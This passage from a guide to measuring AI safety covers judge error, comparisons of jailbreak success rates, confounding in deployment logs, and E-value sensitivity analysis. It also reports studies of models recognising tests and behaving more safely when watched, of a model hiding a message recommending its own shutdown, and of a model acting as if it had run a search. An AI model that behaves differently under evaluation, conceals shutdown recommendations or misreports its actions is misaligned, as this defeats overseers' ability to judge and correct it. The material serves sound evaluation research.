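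Correcting for label error can't fix a comparison between two different quantities, and published comparisons often have this problem. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, the Generation Exploitation attack had a success rate of 89 percent and the GCG attack had 31 percent. But the first figure counted a request as a success if at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the second allowed only one response per request. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no attack, at a setting that makes its responses highly varied. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best attack in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, though with a different judge.

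The paper's example for the condition on measurement has two equally vulnerable systems. Attacks truly succeed half of the time on each, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, but the expected observed success rates are 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. The judge is more likely to label an attack on the second system as successful, but its accuracy is the same on both because the additional false positives offset the additional true positives.

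Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack whose success rate was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based judge scored it, but 64 and 36 percent when ChatGPT did. At least one of the judges must have erred differently on the two models.

### How a shared correction can mislead

Fiedler tested what happens when evaluators calibrate the judge on one model and reuse the resulting error rates for another. A company might do this when it has human labels for its current model but none for the challenger. Before reusing the rates, he proposes checking J for each model, since a low J makes any correction unstable, and ΔJ, the difference between the models' values of J, reported with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is evidence against sharing error rates between the models.

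His simulations compared two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. In one series, he kept ΔJ at 0.05 and varied J. The intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and the bias grew as J fell. In the second series, he fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. By the time ΔJ reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the true difference than the raw scores. PPI++ with human labels for both models stayed comparatively stable in both series.

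He then used real answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with a known answer key, from the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. A random third of the questions served for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used Qwen's error rates for both models. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, were:

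| | Biology | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 | +2.6 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | +2.5 (−1.4 to 6.4) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | +12.6 (−7.1 to 37.4) |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −13.0 (−45.7 to 24.5) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +1.1 (−7.7 to 10.3) |

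In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers and only 75 percent of Gemma's, so the raw difference had the wrong sign. A shared correction divides the raw difference by J, which can magnify it but cannot change its sign. Here it divided −12.7 points by 0.38, which put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero.

The diagnostics gave clear warning. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval of −0.46 to −0.13. Correcting each system separately avoided the confident error, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. Fiedler attributes the overstatement to the poor judge, but the split of the questions probably contributed. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is weak, and his published error rates imply that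 Gemma led by about 13 points on the calibration questions.

The mathematics case is more worrying because the diagnostics looked acceptable. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ, −0.25 to 0.02, included zero. With a better judge, Gemma 4 31B, the values were 0.64 and 0.67, and ΔJ was only −0.03. Gemma and Qwen were practically tied, yet the shared correction made Gemma appear significantly worse with both judges, by 8.9 points with Mistral Large and 5.7 points with Gemma 4 31B.

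One reason is that an interval containing zero doesn't establish that the judge is equally good on both models. Another is that ΔJ measures the wrong combination of errors. If evaluators correct A's rate with the judge's error rates on B, the result is off by:

[θ_A(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ_A)(Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B

Fiedler derives this formula for calibration shared between models. ΔJ is the sum of the two gaps, but the bias depends on a weighted difference between them. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.60 on both systems, so ΔJ is zero, but correcting both with the first system's error rates would make the second look 23 points more vulnerable.

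When an outcome is rare, a gap in specificity shifts the corrected rate far more than an equal gap in sensitivity. A ΔJ of only 0.02 would shift A's corrected rate by 2.4 points if it came entirely from specificity. Evaluators should therefore report the sensitivity and specificity gaps separately, along with ΔJ.

A plausible raw difference is also not evidence that the judge is sound. In the law domain, the raw difference was within 0.1 points of the true one, although Mistral Large, the judge, had a J below 0.2 for both models. It happened to overstate both models' accuracy by similar amounts, so the errors cancelled.

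### Why judges err differently on different systems

Some judges are more lenient with their own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge their own and one another's outputs on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or code passes a test. They compared how often each judge marked a failed criterion as passed in its own outputs and in those of unrelated models.

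On the coding tasks, eight of the twelve judges were clearly more lenient toward their own code. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code, but it was 97 percent accurate overall, so this is a multiple of a small error rate. The results were weaker on the instruction-following tasks, where eleven judges favored their own outputs, but only two by more than chance could explain. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

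If failures are the positive class, self-preference lowers the judge's sensitivity on its own outputs, so an assistant built on the same model as its judge would look safer than an equally unsafe competitor. Clear criteria reduce the influence of the judge's taste, but a model that overlooks a bug while writing code may well overlook it again while judging.

Response style can bias a comparison even when the judge and the systems are unrelated. Suppose one system answers plainly, another tells stories, and 20 percent of each system's responses are unsafe. Eiras and colleagues measured the HarmBench classifier's error rates before and after responses were rewritten as stories. At those rates, the classifier would flag 35 percent of the first system's responses and 24 percent of the second's.

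Habits peculiar to one model can have the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In its human-labeled audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that safety judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the response. A judge's accuracy on one model is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

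The scoring pipeline can also cause label error rates to differ between systems. Some pipelines apply fixed rules first and send only ambiguous responses to a language model. If one system produces more ambiguous responses, the language model assigns a larger share of its labels, and its overall error rates can differ from the other system's even if each part of the pipeline has the same error rates for both.

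*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that the judge's verdicts alone aren't enough to estimate these biases and subtract them, for instance by adding a term for length or style to a statistical model. If a judge prefers long answers, the answers may be better or the judge may be biased, and the verdicts look the same either way. A correction based only on the verdicts therefore reflects what the analyst assumed. Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, is an exception because evaluators can swap the order and see whether the verdict changes.

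### Which cases the judge misses

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often labels are correct, but sometimes it matters more which cases are mislabeled. This happens when evaluators use the label to define groups and then compare another outcome between them. For example, in *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a small language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then estimated how much more the remote jobs paid than comparable on-site ones.

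The model's label would have passed the usual check, because about 95 percent of the postings the model flagged as remote were remote according to their text. But the model missed 55 percent of the postings that employers had marked as remote. Among otherwise similar remote postings, those it missed paid about 8 percent more than those it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs.

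Farahat then altered the labels to see which errors mattered, using the employers' own entries as the truth:

| Label used to define remote jobs | Estimated pay gap (log points) |
|---|---|
| Employer's entry | 0.150 |
| Language model | 0.086 |
| Language model, false alarms removed | 0.077 |
| Language model, misses removed | 0.153 |
| As many misses, but chosen at random | 0.128 |

A gap of 0.150 log points is about 16 percent. Choosing the misses at random removed two thirds of the bias, so most of it came from which postings the model missed rather than how many. The employers' entries also contained errors, and after a blind audit of the postings' text, the corrected gap was about 0.14 log points.

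The same thing can happen in a safety evaluation that uses a model to identify risky requests. Suppose an assistant responds unsafely to 30 percent of 1,000 risky requests and 5 percent of 4,000 ordinary ones, a gap of 25 points. If the labeling model misses a random half of the risky requests, its sensitivity is 0.50 and the measured gap is 22 points. Now suppose the assistant responds unsafely to 40 percent of the subtly worded half of the risky requests and 20 percent of the other half. If the labeling model misses the subtly worded half and catches the other, its sensitivity is still 0.50, but the measured gap is only 11 points.

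Correcting for the number of errors would not fix this. Farahat instead had readers check samples of both flagged and unflagged postings without seeing the salary, then used the difference between the audited and original labels to correct the pay comparison directly. The unflagged group takes more work to audit because the misses are scattered among many correct labels.

### Calibrating each system separately

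Before collecting labels, evaluators should check that both rates use the same definition of "unsafe", the same kinds of request and the same number of attempts. They should then have humans label a random sample of each system's cases without knowing which system produced them. This need not require more labels than a shared calibration. In Fiedler's comparison, PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, and came much closer to the truth than the shared correction did in all three subjects in the table.

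Suppose that the evaluators have already labeled the 200 random conversations from A's log that gave an estimate of 7.5 percent. They now label 200 from B's:

| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 176 | 186 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The diagnostics come next:

| | A | B | Difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
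| Sensitivity | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Specificity | 0.94 | 0.98 | −0.04 |
| J | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.33 (0.05 to 0.61) |

The interval for ΔJ is rough because the samples contain few unsafe conversations, but it excludes zero. The evaluators therefore shouldn't use the same pair of error rates for both assistants.

The evaluators can instead estimate each assistant's rate from that assistant's own human labels. The efficient estimator, which combines those labels with the judge's verdicts on the rest of the log, gives 7.5 percent for A and 10.0 percent for B. The difference is −2.5 points, with an interval of −7.2 to 2.2, whereas the shared correction gave +6.4, with an interval of 3.0 to 9.8. The evaluators can report that the judge flags A more often, but they can't say which assistant is less safe. More labels would narrow the interval, but even if humans read all 2,000 conversations, the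 margin would still be about 2.5 points, so detecting a difference this small would also require larger logs.

A sample large enough to estimate the difference may still be too small to show that the two assistants can safely share a calibration. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* calculates that detecting a ten-point gap between false alarm rates of 20 and 30 percent takes about 292 truly negative cases per condition. By the same kind of calculation, detecting the gap between specificities of 0.94 and 0.98 would take about 375 safe conversations from each assistant. If evaluators have fewer than that and find no significant gap, they should still calibrate separately.

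When both systems answer the same prompts, evaluators can check the comparison itself by assigning trusted reference labels to both responses for a random sample of prompts, then comparing the difference between systems under those labels with the difference under the automatic scorer. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* did this for two follow-up prompts to questions about things that don't exist, such as invented films. One prompt asked the model to reconsider, and the other expressed certainty that the model knew the answer. On 300 matched cases, the automatic scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after the expression of certainty. Under the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer had seemed accurate in a pooled check, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 0.92. However, the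 reference labels came from another language model, so the experiment shows that the finding depends on the rater but doesn't establish which rater was right.

Correcting each condition from a small sample can leave the difference too uncertain to tell which condition is worse. In the same study, another pair of prompts had 48 calibration cases per condition, and the corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. When the interval is that wide, evaluators should publish the raw difference only as a description of what the scorer flagged, and should not claim that either condition is worse.

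## Finding the unobserved factors that could confound a comparison

Users chose between assistants A and B themselves, so an unrecorded factor may explain some of the difference between the two logs. Evaluators need a list of candidate factors before they can calculate how much such a factor might matter.

### Listing the candidates

Which factors could confound a comparison depends on the question. "Is A less safe than B?" may mean "What would happen if all of B's users moved to A?", with each product's own filters and instructions in place. Or it may mean "Is the model inside A less safe than the model inside B?" A filter that only A has is part of the system being compared in the first case, but a confounder in the second.

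More factors can confound a comparison when the question is why one system does better. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of newer model families, which need less computation to reach a given benchmark score. Their architecture may be the reason, but over the same years developers also began choosing training data that resembles the benchmarks, so calendar time confounds the effect of architecture.

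Evaluators next draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences. In the comparison of assistants A and B, the arrow of interest runs from the assistant to the outcome, whether the conversation is unsafe. Evaluators then ask who or what decided which assistant handled each conversation, and add everything that influenced that decision. A confounder has one path to the choice of assistant and another to the outcome that doesn't pass through the assistant.

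Drawing every arrow between the factors themselves is rarely possible. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, proposes a rule that needs only two answers about each factor: does it influence the exposure (here, the assistant), and does it influence the outcome? For A and B, the answers might be:

| Factor | Influences which assistant? | Influences whether the conversation is unsafe? | Role |
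|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiness of the request | Yes, through A's reputation | Yes | Confounder |
| User's language | Yes, if A supports more languages | Yes, if safeguards are weaker in some | Confounder |
| Past violations on the account | No, but they indicate intent, which does | No, but they indicate intent, which does | Proxy for a confounder |
| Which assistant the sign-up page happened to list first | Yes | Only through the assistant | Instrument |
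| Length of the response | No, the assistant determines it | Possibly | Mediator |
| Whether the user reported the conversation | No, the assistant and the outcome both influence it | No | Collider |

Evaluators should adjust for the recorded factors that influence the choice, the outcome or both, and for proxies of an unrecorded common cause. Adjusting means comparing A with B among conversations that are alike in those factors. In the earlier example where A attracted more risky requests, comparing risky requests only with other risky requests would have shown that the assistants were equally safe.

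The last three rows are exceptions. Adjusting for an instrument can amplify the bias from an unrecorded confounder. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect the evaluators want to measure. If A is less safe because it writes longer answers, comparing only answers of equal length hides that difference in safety. A collider is a common effect of two other factors, and selecting cases by it can create a spurious association between them. Suppose A has a prominent report button and B hides its own. Users will report trivial faults in A but only serious ones in B, so B will look worse in a sample of reported conversations.

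Factors that influence both sides but that the log doesn't record need a sensitivity analysis. For A and B, these might be the user's intent and expertise.

Software can also confound a comparison. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model will look worse than it is. A router can act only on the information it receives, so evaluators who have all of that information can adjust for it if the router sometimes sent similar queries to both models being compared. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough in practice.

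### Three problems that share a name

Researchers often use "confounding" for three problems that need different remedies:

| Problem | Example | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Something influences both which system handles a case and the outcome | Users with risky requests prefer A | Adjust for recorded factors, and run a sensitivity analysis for the rest |
| Evaluators tested the systems under different conditions | A answered through agent software, B directly | Rerun both under the same conditions, or measure the effect of the condition on each system |
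| The test differs from deployment | The models recognize the test and behave better | Test on cases from deployment, reweight the results to match its mix of cases, and check the forecast after release |

Only the first is confounding in the strict sense. In the second, the evaluators changed two things at once. If all of A's cases went through the agent software and none of B's did, no adjustment within the data can separate the software's effect from the assistant's, so estimating the software's effect requires another experiment.

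In the third case, the comparison may be correct for the test but a poor guide to deployment. König and colleagues would call this a threat to external validity (whether a finding applies elsewhere), whereas confounding threatens internal validity (whether the finding reflects a real causal effect). A measure of how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the result, such as the E-value, addresses only internal validity.

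### When users choose the model and rate its output

Deployment logs are the main case of strict confounding. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study logs in which the same hidden trait influences which model a user picks and how the user rates the output. For instance, a reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously. Their diagram has five variables:

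- X, the recorded context, such as the prompt and any attached documents
- U, the user's unrecorded state, such as taste, expertise or intent
- A, the model
- M, the output
- Y, the score that the output receives, between 0 and 1

U confounds the comparison because it has arrows to both A and Y. The diagram has no arrow from U to the output because U is assumed not to influence the output once the context and the model are fixed. It also has no direct arrow from the model to the score because the model is assumed to influence the score only through the output. This second assumption would be wrong if users judged a familiar brand more kindly.

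The following invented numbers show how badly a log can mislead. Users can report a response as harmful, and the metric is the share of responses they report. For one kind of request, A's answer is blunt 60 percent of the time and B's is blunt 20 percent of the time. Half of the users are tolerant and half are strict:

| Share of answers reported | Blunt answers | Cautious answers |
|---|---|---|
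| By tolerant users | 5% | 1% |
| By strict users | 25% | 5% |
| By an even mix of both | 15% | 3% |

If A served everyone, users would report 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 3 = 10.2 percent of its answers. If B served everyone, they would report 5.4 percent. But suppose 90 percent of A's users are tolerant and 90 percent of B's are strict. The log then shows 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.2 percent for A and more than 5.4 percent for B, which reverses the ranking.

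Comparing similar outputs within the log doesn't remove the confounding from differences in user tolerance. A's more tolerant users report 7 percent of its blunt answers, while B's users report 23 percent of equally blunt ones. If the two assistants handle equally many requests, pooling all the blunt answers gives a report rate of 11 percent instead of 15 percent, the average for the two user groups, because most of the blunt answers went to A's users.

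Jin and Syrgkanis combine two other sources of data. In a small randomized experiment, chance decides which model answers each user, so an even mix of users rates the blunt answers, and the experiment gives the unbiased scores of 15 and 3 percent. Evaluators then replay each model on stored contexts to learn what it would have written, which gives the 60 and 20 percent. In their notation, r*(x, m) is the average score that output m receives in context x during the experiment, and the value of model a in context x is:

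q(x, a) = average of r*(x, M) over the outputs M that model a produces in context x

Averaging q over all contexts gives the model's overall value. The log doesn't appear in the formula, and its confounding therefore does no harm. The proof relies on five assumptions:

1. Chance alone decides which model answers in the experiment.
2. Replay produces the same range of outputs as real use, and the experiment contains outputs of every kind that replay produces.
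3. The same user would give the same output in the same context the same score, on average, in the log, in the experiment and after any change of model.
4. The user's hidden state doesn't influence the output except through the recorded context.
5. The experiment's contexts come from the population that the evaluators care about.

A randomized experiment that includes both assistants doesn't require replay, since evaluators can compare the average scores of the two groups. Replay is still useful when ratings are scarce, because evaluators can use each rating of a blunt answer to help assess every model that gives blunt answers.

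The log can reduce noise in the same way, but only when randomized ratings are very scarce. Jin and Syrgkanis tested several methods for choosing the best of 20 summarization systems for each news article. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomized ones, the best method that used the log fell short of the ideal choice by 0.0128 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121. Both the log and the experiment were simulated from stored summaries, so these results don't show how strong confounding is in real logs.

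Many safety metrics avoid part of this problem because the label comes from a judge that reads only the text. The user's hidden state can then affect the label only through the request and the response. Evaluators can therefore compare both assistants by replaying the same requests and judging the responses, without running an experiment. This is not enough if harm depends on something outside the text, such as whether a question about lethal doses came from a nurse or a poisoner.

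### Conversations with several turns

Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their result to a single response because the fourth assumption usually fails in longer conversations. After a refusal, a determined user rephrases the request while a merely curious one gives up, so the user's hidden intent influences what the assistant writes next. Replaying one of A's logged conversations using B in place of A doesn't help, since the user wrote the later messages in reply to A. Frauen and colleagues point out that for AI agents, confounding can enter at every step because each action changes what the agent sees next. They also consider adapting sensitivity analysis to the evaluation of language models a largely open problem.

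One workaround is to replay only the next response. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the reply. They call this a single-turn approximation.

For GPT-5.4, the study compared the forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior with the rates after release and split the error into two parts. The first came from using conversations with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4's own, and by itself it would have made the worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The second came from differences between the replay software and the live product, which did more harm to the forecasts and caused most of the largest errors. The forecast rate of GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search was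 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The graders labeled only the final response, so the study doesn't show how well replay would predict the share of whole conversations that become unsafe.

For whole conversations, the reliable method is to randomly assign each user to an assistant from the first message and compare the two groups directly, which doesn't require the fourth assumption.

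### Software around the model

Evaluators often test a model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, divides up its task or gives it tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the effect of scaffolds by giving six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The analysis used 60,112 scored responses from four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the model refuses the right requests.

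Two scaffolds changed the average share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. One lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, and the other adds a critic that reviews the model's draft. The third, called map-reduce, splits each question into subtasks and lowered the average by 7.3 points. Splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the model was in effect answering a different question. Asking questions without answer options, on its own, changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. Some of that gap may be label error, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones.

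The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If one lab tested Opus through map-reduce and another tested Llama 4 directly, subtracting an average map-reduce effect would not make the scores comparable. The effect has to be measured on the models being compared.

### Whether the model recognizes the test

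Models can often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work, it classified at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of those from real users. When two systems take the same test, this awareness is usually a mediator, although some researchers call it a confounder. Whether the test is recognized depends partly on which system takes it, and recognition affects the system's answers. The better score is therefore real but may not carry over to deployment.

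The strongest evidence that knowledge about testing can change scores comes from an experiment by Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. They fine-tuned three models on synthetic documents about typical features of evaluations, such as ethical dilemmas and placeholder text. Refusals on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, changed as follows:

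| Model | Before | After training on evaluation documents | After control training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 9.7% | 30.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3 | 8.0% | 22.7% | 5.1% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 50.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% |

The control was training on random web text for Qwen3 and GLM, and a model from earlier work for Nemotron. About a third of Nemotron's increase also appeared in its control. GLM refused less often after either kind of training, so fine-tuning itself probably explains the drop. GLM also became less harmful in the tasks it didn't refuse.

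The experiment didn't measure behavior in deployment, and the documents may have made some models more cautious everywhere. Nemotron's refusal rate on harmless requests that look dangerous also rose, from 4.5 to 12.2 percent on one benchmark.

Evidence about what models say in their reasoning is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned that the scenario might be a test, and in 39 percent of those where it did not. This comparison may be confounded, because an obviously contrived scenario could both make the model suspect a test and make the danger easier to spot.

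An experiment on eight open-weight models avoided that problem by editing the models' reasoning. Researchers either inserted a remark about being tested roughly a third of the way through, or cut such remarks and let the model continue. Answers to safety, alignment, moral and political questions hardly changed on average, though a few models shifted noticeably on particular benchmarks. The models may have settled on an answer before the remark appeared, since a remark at the very start had a larger effect on the political questions. The models also rarely behaved unsafely on the safety benchmarks to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

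Telling a model outright that it is being tested can have a much larger effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. An explicit note about evaluation reduced this bias almost to zero in Claude Opus 4.7.

Discarding the responses that mention a test doesn't remove the influence of test awareness. Nemotron's gain in safety persisted on most benchmarks among responses that never mentioned a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of six open-weight models distinguished benchmark questions from real chats better than chance, but that this signal barely predicted whether a model would mention a test (the rank correlation was always below 0.19). The signal may partly reflect the style of the questions. Discarding responses also selects on a mediator, which can bias the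 comparison if one system mentions tests more often than the other.

Using real conversations as test cases is a better remedy. In simulated deployments by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 showed signs of awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

### Randomizing, pairing and fixing

Evaluators who control the comparison can often make a sensitivity analysis for confounding unnecessary.

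If evaluators assign users to assistants at random, no other factor, recorded or not, can influence which assistant a user gets. The groups may still differ by chance, but the ordinary confidence interval allows for that. Evaluators have to compare users by the assistant they were assigned, even if some switched, and avoid losing more conversations from one group than from the other. Otherwise, users' own choices can confound the comparison again.

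Pairing, which means sending the same prompts to both systems, works equally well for single responses, because whatever makes a request risky is then the same for both systems.

Holding a condition such as the scaffold, answer format or number of attempts the same for every model prevents it from explaining a difference in their scores, but the result holds only for the chosen setting. When Gringras posed the same sycophancy questions in two formats, GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with open answers. Even a careful multiple-choice comparison could therefore lead a company that will use open answers to choose the wrong model.

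When the deployment setting is unknown or varied, evaluators can randomize the conditions as well. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Propensity Inference*. They studied actions that a model's operators would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. They varied 12 features of the scenarios independently, including whether the model had a stated goal and whether humans would review its actions, which let them estimate each feature's effect separately. A stated goal and a conflict between the model's goals and humans' goals were among the features with the largest effects.

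None of these designs corrects the judge, whose errors may still differ between systems, or guarantees that a test resembles deployment.

For A and B, the easiest improvement is to take the opening messages from both logs, send each one to both assistants, and judge all the responses. Users' choices then can't explain a difference in the first response. To compare whole conversations, the company would have to assign new users to A or B at random. If it has only the existing logs, users' intent and expertise remain possible confounders, and the evaluators have to work out how strong the confounding would need to be to change the conclusion.

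## Calculating how much an unmeasured confounder could change the result

Users who wanted unsafe output may have preferred assistant A. If the evaluators assume a strength for that unrecorded preference and a size for the effect of intent on risk, they can calculate how much of the observed ratio of 1.71 remains after adjusting for confounding. For now, we assume that every label is correct, so confounding is the only systematic error.

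### One yes-or-no confounder

The simplest confounder has two values. In some conversations the user deliberately probes for unsafe output, and in the rest the user doesn't. Three numbers describe it:

- p₁, the share of A's conversations in which the user probes
- p₀, the same share for B
- R, how many times as likely a probing conversation is to be unsafe as an ordinary one with the same assistant

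Let T be the true ratio of A's risk to B's among users of the same kind, and assume that it is the same for both kinds. If B's ordinary conversations are unsafe at a rate r, its probing ones are unsafe at a rate rR. B's overall rate is the weighted average:

B's rate = (1 − p₀) · r + p₀ · rR = r · [1 + p₀(R − 1)]

A's risk is T times as high for each kind of user, and A has its own mix of users:

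A's rate = T · r · [1 + p₁(R − 1)]

Dividing A's rate by B's cancels r:

observed ratio = T · [1 + p₁(R − 1)] / [1 + p₀(R − 1)]

The fraction after T is the bias factor, the number by which confounding multiplies the true ratio. In *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015), Ding and VanderWeele credit the formula to the epidemiologist Schlesselman.

Suppose users probe in 40 percent of A's conversations and 10 percent of B's, and probing triples the risk. The bias factor is (1 + 0.4 × 2) / (1 + 0.1 × 2) = 1.8 / 1.2, or 1.5. Dividing 1.71 by 1.5 gives a true ratio of 1.14. Dividing the confidence limits by 1.5 changes the interval from 1.29–2.27 to 0.86–1.51, which includes 1, so the data no longer show that A is less safe.

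The difference in percentage points also shrinks. If A's users had used B instead, 7.0 × 1.5 = 10.5 percent of their conversations would have been unsafe. A therefore adds 1.5 points to its own users' risk, compared with 5.0 points in the raw comparison.

With B's share of probing conversations fixed at 10 percent, the corrected ratio for other values is:

| Probing multiplies the risk by | 20% of A's conversations | 40% | 60% |
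|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

If the shares are 40 and 10 percent, the tipping point is an R of about 4.1, above which A is the safer assistant.

The bias factor depends on the shares as well as their ratio. Shares of 4 and 1 percent have the same ratio as 40 and 10, but with R = 3 they give a bias factor of only 1.06, because a rare kind of user can't shift an overall rate much unless the effect on risk is very large. Shares of 80 and 20 percent give 1.86, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

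### A bound that doesn't need the shares

It is hard to supply three numbers about a factor that nobody recorded, and many confounders, such as a user's expertise, have more than two levels. Ding and VanderWeele derived a bound that needs only two numbers and holds for any unmeasured confounder, or for several together:

- K is the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among A's users than among B's.
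- R is now the largest ratio of risks between any two levels of the confounder, with the same assistant.

The true ratio is then at least the observed ratio divided by the bounding factor:

bounding factor = K · R / (K + R − 1)

For the effect on A's own users, a short argument shows why. Measure risk in multiples of B's risk at the safest level of the confounder, so that B's risk at every level lies between 1 and R. Let m be the average risk that A's users would have had with B. Since no level is more than K times as common among A's users, it is possible to set aside a fraction 1/K of B's users with exactly the same mix as A's. They contribute m/K to B's average. The others have a risk of at least 1 and contribute at least 1 − 1/K. The bias factor is m divided by B's average, so it is at most:

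m / (m/K + 1 − 1/K)

This grows with m, and m can't exceed R. Setting m = R gives the bounding factor.

In the example of users who probe, K is 40/10 = 4 and R is 3, which gives a bounding factor of 12/6 = 2. The actual bias factor is 1.5, and it would reach 2 only if users probed in all of A's conversations and a quarter of B's.

The bound also strengthens the old argument that smoking causes lung cancer. In a study by Hammond and Horn, smokers had 10.73 times non-smokers' risk of lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues' reasoning implies that a hidden factor would need risk ratios of at least 10.73 with both smoking and cancer to explain this. Ding and VanderWeele show that a factor with both ratios equal to 10.73 would still not be enough. Its bounding factor is 5.63, and dividing 10.73 by 5.63 leaves a true ratio of at least 1.91, with a confidence interval of 1.42 to 2.55.

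Ding and VanderWeele qualify the words "without assumptions" in their title. The inequality needs no assumption about the confounder's structure, but an analyst who uses it to conclude that the true ratio is at least some value, because K and R are both below 2, is assuming those limits on K and R.

Evaluators who care about percentage points can use the same bounding factor. For A's users, the true difference is at least A's rate minus the product of B's rate and the bounding factor, which is 12 − 7 × 2 = −2 points in the example. Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, derived conditions for explaining away a difference. In their later paper, they recommend stating the confounder's strength as ratios even when the effect is a difference, because conditions stated as differences become weaker as the confounder gains more levels.

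### The E-value

A confounder can explain away an observed ratio only if its bounding factor is at least as large as that ratio. Many combinations of K and R meet this condition. For a ratio of 1.71, they are:

| Confounder's ratio with the choice of assistant (K) | Smallest ratio with the outcome (R) that suffices |
|---|---|
| 1.71 or less | none |
| 2 | 6.00 |
| 2.82 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.86 |

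The E-value, a name that VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, summarizes this curve by the point where the two ratios are equal. Writing E for both K and R and RR for the observed ratio gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR. This is a quadratic equation, and its larger solution is:

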